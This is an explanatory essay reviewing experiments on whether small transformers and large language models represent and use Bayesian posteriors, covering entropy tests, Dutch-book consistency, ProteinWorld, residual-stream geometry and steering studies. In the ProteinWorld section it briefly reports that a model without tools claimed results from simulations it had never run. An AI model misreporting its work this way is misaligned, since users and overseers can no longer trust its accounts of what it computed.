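Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 2.7 million weights each, on tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. One was the secret-code task, in which a code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Every training sequence used a new random code, and the test used 2,000 codes absent from training, so the network could not have relied on memorised codes.

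The main measure was *entropy*, which describes how spread out a prediction is. After five pairs, fifteen outputs remain possible, and the correct entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. The entropy of the network's predictions was off by 0.003 bits on average. A prediction spread evenly over the wrong fifteen outputs would have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For new inputs, the network misplaced about 2.7 per cent of its probability.

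These controls rule out a table of codes, but the transformer could still be crossing off the outputs that have already appeared, which gives the same predictions without weighing 20! hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the task is easy in this way. They trained three other kinds of network on the same problems. An LSTM, an older design, reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Mamba, a newer design, has a memory that responds more flexibly to the input. A multilayer perceptron takes in the whole sequence at once, without attention or a running memory.

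| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall of stored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The LSTM did as well as the others on the secret-code task but failed at every other task. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the secret-code task requires remembering only the set of outputs seen so far, which fits in a fixed-size memory.

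A similar doubt applies to one of their findings about the transformer's internal states. In the last layers, the states for the code task lay along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the posterior. But for a new input, that entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a network that merely counted the pairs would produce the same curve.

### Tracking a hidden state

The hidden-state task is harder to explain away. It resembles the press that wears out unseen, with five hidden states, five possible symbols and no foreman to intervene. Each sequence started with a description of the probabilities that governed it, drawn afresh every time, and the network had to update its prediction after each symbol. Crossing off does not help here, because no symbol settles anything for good. (The paper describes the network's target as the next symbol in one place and as the hidden state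 in another. If it was the hidden state, training directly rewarded the network for reporting the posterior.)

A transformer tuned for this task had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length it had trained on. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. Renaming the hidden states made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise in error as strong evidence that the network learned a procedure that it repeats at every position.

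The network cannot be using the textbook procedure, which updates the belief once per symbol and needs the result of each update before starting the next. The network has nine layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so it can perform at most nine such updates in sequence. It must either combine many symbols at once or rely on the most recent ones. Relying on recent symbols would probably work quite well, since old symbols soon stop mattering when the hidden state changes often, and it would also carry over to longer sequences. In either case, nobody has yet written down the algorithm the network uses to match Bayes' rule.

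Two further results show how much a match depends on the details. The transformer in the table is almost the same size as the tuned one, but its error on the same task is about 650 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version without attention in the last two layers. Over its training range this network was very nearly as-if Bayesian, with an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, which would pass most tests. At 50 symbols, beyond that range, its error was 1.79 bits, when the largest possible error is 2.32.

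Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing the network's input-output function, although their abstract presents the experiments as a way to distinguish genuine probabilistic inference from heuristics. They also found that removing any one layer raised the error on the code task more than tenfold. This shows that every layer contributes to the answer, but not that any layer holds a posterior, since removing a layer can disrupt the computation even if that layer doesn't represent one.

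### Language models as forecasters

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text, so tests on language models often check for consistency instead. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor has. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, summarise that paper as finding that language models violate exchangeability. They also cite two other results. Jannik Kossen and colleagues found in 2024 that the weight of a piece of evidence depends on its position in the text, and Leon Chlon and colleagues concluded in 2026 that language models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orderings.

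Averaging predictions over orderings can hide a dependence on order that no prior over a fixed bias could produce. The fixed-step machine gave 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads. The average is 0.5, exactly what a uniform prior gives.

Filbry and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, starts with a test Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Suppose a model gives a 0.30 probability that a film will score at least 95 per cent with critics, and 0.25 that it will score at least 90 per cent. If the model will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell it a ticket on the first claim for 30 cents and buy one from it on the second for 25 cents, each ticket paying a dollar if its claim is true. The model loses 5 cents whatever the film scores, and another dollar if the score is at least 90 but below 95. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and one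 exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability.

When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and law. When they asked for them in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. The models can evidently apply the laws of probability to numbers in the same conversation, but they seem to lack a single stored opinion that they use in every conversation.

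### Updating with and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then compared models' updates with Bayes' rule in two games. In one, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. No outside source gives the probability of a "yes" for each animal, so they used the model's own estimates. For example, a model might have narrowed the animal down to an otter or a cat and consider them equally likely. If it gives "Does it swim?" a 0.95 chance of a yes for the otter and 0.1 for the cat, then a yes should raise its probability for the otter to 0.90, and an update to 0.7 would be inconsistent with its own estimates.

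The other game, *ProteinWorld*, has a correct answer that does not depend on the model. A program invents eight classes of protein and six experiments, with made-up names, so the model cannot have read about them. The model receives the prior, the exact distributions and the results so far, and must give the probability of each class.

Five open models did badly at both games when they answered immediately. By the end, each gave the right answer a probability at least 0.3 lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. Three of the models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and when they did, their answers in ProteinWorld came very close to the exact posterior. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. In the animal game, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

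A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihood, so a solver has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but without tools, correctly identified the need to simulate but reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

A model that writes out the prior, multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the result is carrying out Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues report that such a model's mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. Xue and Rahnev's criterion for an explicit use of Bayes' rule therefore looks easy to meet here, provided that the written steps really produce the answer. Changing a number in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would test this directly.

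But this success is weak evidence on the older question about prediction. In ProteinWorld the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihood and asks for a posterior, so the model is solving a stated mathematical problem. It could solve such problems perfectly and still not weigh any hypotheses when it predicts the next word of a novel. The failures without reasoning are equally weak evidence, since a person who cannot do such calculations in her head may still judge distances almost optimally.

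### Does a language model have credences?

Researchers who run such tests usually write that a model "believes" something with a probability of, say, 0.7. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such statements. First, scientists generally intend them literally, as true or false descriptions of the model. Second, it is at least plausible that language models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Third, even if language models have credences, the statements in the literature could be generally false, because the usual experiments may not measure those credences reliably.

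Filbry and colleagues measure a model's probabilities in two ways, by asking the model for a number and by reading the probability it gives to the token for each possible answer. The two measurements could disagree. Suppose that a model, told of seven heads in ten tosses, writes that the chance of another head is 67 per cent, but gives "heads" a probability of 90 per cent when it has to continue the list of results. It isn't obvious that either number represents the model's estimate for the coin. The second may reflect how people write lists of tosses.

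The results about separate conversations are also hard to interpret. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3 in one conversation and 0.5 in another, with no new evidence, one could say that it has no settled credence or that it has a separate credence in each conversation. The second reading suits a network with fixed weights, because anything specific to a conversation exists only while the network processes it. On this reading, the residual stream is the natural place to look for a credence.

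### A triangle in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences. One source of these sequences, Mess3, has three hidden states. An observer's belief state consists of a probability for each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional projection of the final residual stream that closely resembled this fractal.

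A perfect predictor's internal state must determine the causal state, so some match was to be expected in a well-trained network. The new finding was that the network represents the beliefs in a simple format. Weighted sums of its activations recover them, so even a very limited reader can use the information.

For a source like Mess3, though, the belief can be calculated from the prediction. Suppose each hidden state emits its own symbol with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. If an observer gives state A a probability of 0.7725 for the next step, she should predict symbol A with probability 0.7725 × 0.9 + 0.2275 × 0.05, or 0.7066. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.7066 and dividing by 0.85 recovers 0.7725. A network that represented only its next prediction would therefore contain the whole triangle, slightly rescaled. Shai and colleagues argue that their finding is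 not trivial, and it is more informative for sources in which different beliefs lead to the same next prediction. However, decoding alone cannot show that the network uses the triangle.

### The same search in Gemma

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about nine billion weights, trained on ordinary text. He used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a list of 16,384. He grouped features that point in related directions, fitted a triangle or a higher-dimensional version of one to each group, and kept the 13 groups that fitted best. For comparison, he also grouped features at random, and three of these random groups passed the same screening.

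Several features can seem to fill a triangle when each covers a different patch of it. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether a point's full set of coordinates in the triangle predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 real groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both places. None of the random groups passed in either place.

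This shows that the groups contain structure, but that structure need not be a posterior. Two informative numbers usually predict better together than either does alone, as temperature and day of the week do for an ice-cream shop's sales. Levinson raises a version of this objection himself. He thinks the group with the most consistent result, which has 26 features, may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of encoding one mixture.

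Levinson also tried to steer the model by pushing its residual stream towards a chosen corner. One language model had labelled the corners, and another judged whether the continuation fitted the label. The best score was 0.419, for a group that seems to distinguish first, second and third person. But the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most of the real ones, and the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Only the grammatical-person group did well on both prediction and steering. Levinson states that he has no causal proof that the model tracks beliefs. He also could not check whether any point in the triangle was correct, because he had no known posterior over grammatical person to compare it with.

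### Steering between dice

Researchers can run the stronger test in small networks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources, which in the simplest experiment were three biased dice. They found that each die corresponds to a direction in the middle layers, which they call a *task vector*. The residual stream is approximately a weighted average of the three vectors, plus a part that depends on the latest roll. As the rolls accumulate, the weights closely follow the posterior over the dice.

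To test whether the transformer uses the posterior it represents, Yan and colleagues overwrote the posterior weights with random ones and checked the predictions. For example, if three dice land on six with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the posterior weights on them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the next roll should be a six with probability 0.40. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 should lower that probability to 0.16, although the recorded rolls are the same. The predictions moved most of the way to those implied by the new weights. The average divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 in a similar experiment with sequences in which each symbol depends on the last. In a control test, swapping the labels of the vectors largely destroyed the effect, so it depends on which vector stands for which source and not just on disturbing the right part of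 the network.

This is good evidence that the network uses a posterior over the three dice. But when Yan and colleagues added many more dice to its training, each of them rare, the network also learned a rival method that let it predict dice it had not been trained on. This method uses a different part of the residual stream, which is nearly at right angles to the task vectors and encodes statistics of the sequence, such as the frequency of each face.

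They deleted the two mechanisms one at a time to separate their effects. They measured the damage as a share of what the network gains from seeing the sequence of rolls, so a loss of more than 100 per cent means that it did worse than it would with no rolls to go on. Without the task vectors, the network lost 211 per cent of this gain on the familiar dice and 12 per cent on new ones. Without the other mechanism, it lost 4 per cent on the familiar dice and 96 per cent on new ones.

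The second mechanism does not use a posterior over memorised dice, but it may still be Bayesian inference. Yan and colleagues introduce it as what Bayes' rule would give with a vague prior over all possible dice. If every die is equally probable beforehand, the chance of a six after four sixes in ten rolls is (4+1)/(10+6), or 0.31, which can be calculated from the counts alone. A network that keeps the frequencies and the number of rolls has the same information as the counting machine, so anyone who accepts that the counting machine encodes a posterior should accept that the network does too.

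This pattern fails for some sources. In another experiment, the hidden source was a string of balanced brackets, inserted piece by piece among random symbols. The number of brackets still open left between 58 and 84 per cent of the variation in the residual stream unexplained, while the full string of earlier brackets explained all but about 3 per cent. This network behaves as if it stores the earlier brackets themselves rather than a summary of them.

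### Evidence from two effects

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, asked whether a network can combine clues in a way that did not appear in its training data. They trained 45 small transformers with 4,051 weights each. The data came in groups of three symbols, in random order. One symbol stood for a cause, which was plus or minus with equal probability. The other two stood for effects, each of which matched the cause with the same fixed probability. There were three such systems, with match probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each had its own alphabet.

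If the probability is 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus. Two plus effects make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and two conflicting effects make them even. In one of the three systems, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld training on the cause whenever it came after both effects. The network learned from that system what one effect implies, but it could learn how to combine two effects only from the other two systems. This resembles a test of Bayesian transfer.

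The networks approximately passed the test. On the withheld cases, their divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall average, but far below that of a random baseline. When two effects agreed, the networks' odds moved less than they should have.

Unexpectedly, attention roughly averages the contributions of the two effects, so a second plus leaves the result unchanged and a minus cancels the first plus. One direction in the residual stream therefore encodes whether the evidence favours plus, favours minus or is balanced, but not how strong it is. The overall size of the residual stream reflects the number of effects, and is smaller after two than after one. Just before predicting, the network divides the stream by its size, which enlarges the part that carries the belief. The odds then come out near 16 to 1 in the systems with full training. In the withheld system the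 stream shrank only 67 per cent as much, which explains the shortfall.

To test whether the network uses the belief, the researchers pushed the residual stream along the direction that carries it and compared two predictions. Suppose each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8. If a network has seen one effect and gives the cause a 0.8 probability of being plus, it should give the other effect a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, of being plus. If a push raises the first probability to 0.94, the second should rise to 0.76. The two predictions followed this relation closely over the whole range of pushes, most closely in the system with the strongest link between cause and effect. The same internal state therefore produces coherent predictions about the cause and the other effect, which a separate habit for each prediction would not guarantee.

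Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism an implementation of genuine Bayesian inference for this task. Less generously, the network averages votes and then applies a learned scale. The two descriptions give the same result wherever the scale is right, because adding log-odds is Bayes' rule for independent clues. They differ in the withheld system, where the rule would have given the full 16 to 1. The network fell short of that, as it easily could if it borrowed its scale from similar cases.

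### Two agents, edited separately

Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting agents, each with its own hidden memory. Weighted sums of the final residual stream accounted for at least 99.2 per cent of the variation in the correct beliefs about each agent. The beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the stream.

They then replaced the belief in one agent's part of the stream with the one that a different history would have produced, leaving the other agent's part unchanged. If the network uses the beliefs, its next prediction should match the one that Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between having no effect and matching that prediction perfectly. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions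 depend on beliefs, not just stored cases. Ehrlich and colleagues also report that they could not steer every process this way.

Their results also bear on which hidden variables a posterior is about. Outputs alone cannot settle that, because the same process can have several descriptions, but these descriptions need different amounts of memory. In a version of the game of telephone, up to five agents pass messages round a ring. With five agents, a joint belief about the whole system takes 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs about each agent take 40 in total. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation in the joint belief would take 124 dimensions, about eleven times as many as the network used, so the network seems to track the agents separately. Ehrlich and colleagues add that features can overlap in ways that this kind of count misses, and that a process may split into agents in more than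 one way. They don't know which split a transformer would use.

### How far do small networks speak for language models?

Tests on the small networks show convincingly that training only to predict the next symbol can produce an internal state that encodes a posterior and that the network uses to predict. These networks had no special components for handling probability, so a large language model could in principle develop such a state too.

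These experiments don't show whether language models trained on ordinary text represent a posterior. In the experiments with dice, causes and agents, the researchers designed the data so that a few hidden variables explained all of it, and they knew the correct belief at every step. Ordinary text has no agreed list of hidden variables. Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that the training data determine which mechanism develops. With a few common sources, their networks learned a posterior over those sources, but with many rare ones they came to rely on frequencies instead. The amount of data for each source caused the change, and making the network wider only delayed it. Language models learn from text on both common and rare topics, so a single model may represent a posterior for some topics and rely on frequencies for others.

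Agarwal and colleagues argue that a network that cannot follow Bayes' rule on their simple tasks cannot do so in natural language, which seems too strong. Language models that answer without reasoning fail at ProteinWorld, which uses invented proteins, but they might still weigh hypotheses well about subjects that are common in their training data, such as which language a passage is in. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether similar structures arise in large models, and Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly.

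The evidence from large models is mostly observational. Yan and colleagues found that in 11 of 12 pretrained models, the internal states for familiar word tasks moved towards a task vector as examples accumulated. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 statements by one of three invented characters. The weight on the right character rose from 1/3 to 0.95, much as a posterior would.

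The final weight of 0.95 may be a rough indicator of which character the text resembles, not a probability. Even if each statement were only 1.1 times as probable from the right character as from either of the others, 128 independent statements should give odds of about 100,000 to 1, whereas a weight of 0.95 corresponds to 19 to 1. Yan and colleagues did not steer the large models with these vectors, and they leave that for future work.

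A more decisive experiment would combine the two kinds of study. Researchers could give an open language model a problem with a known posterior, such as ProteinWorld, have it answer without written reasoning, look for the posterior in its residual stream, and overwrite it. In the nearest existing result, Dai and colleagues could decode a belief state but could not steer the model with it.
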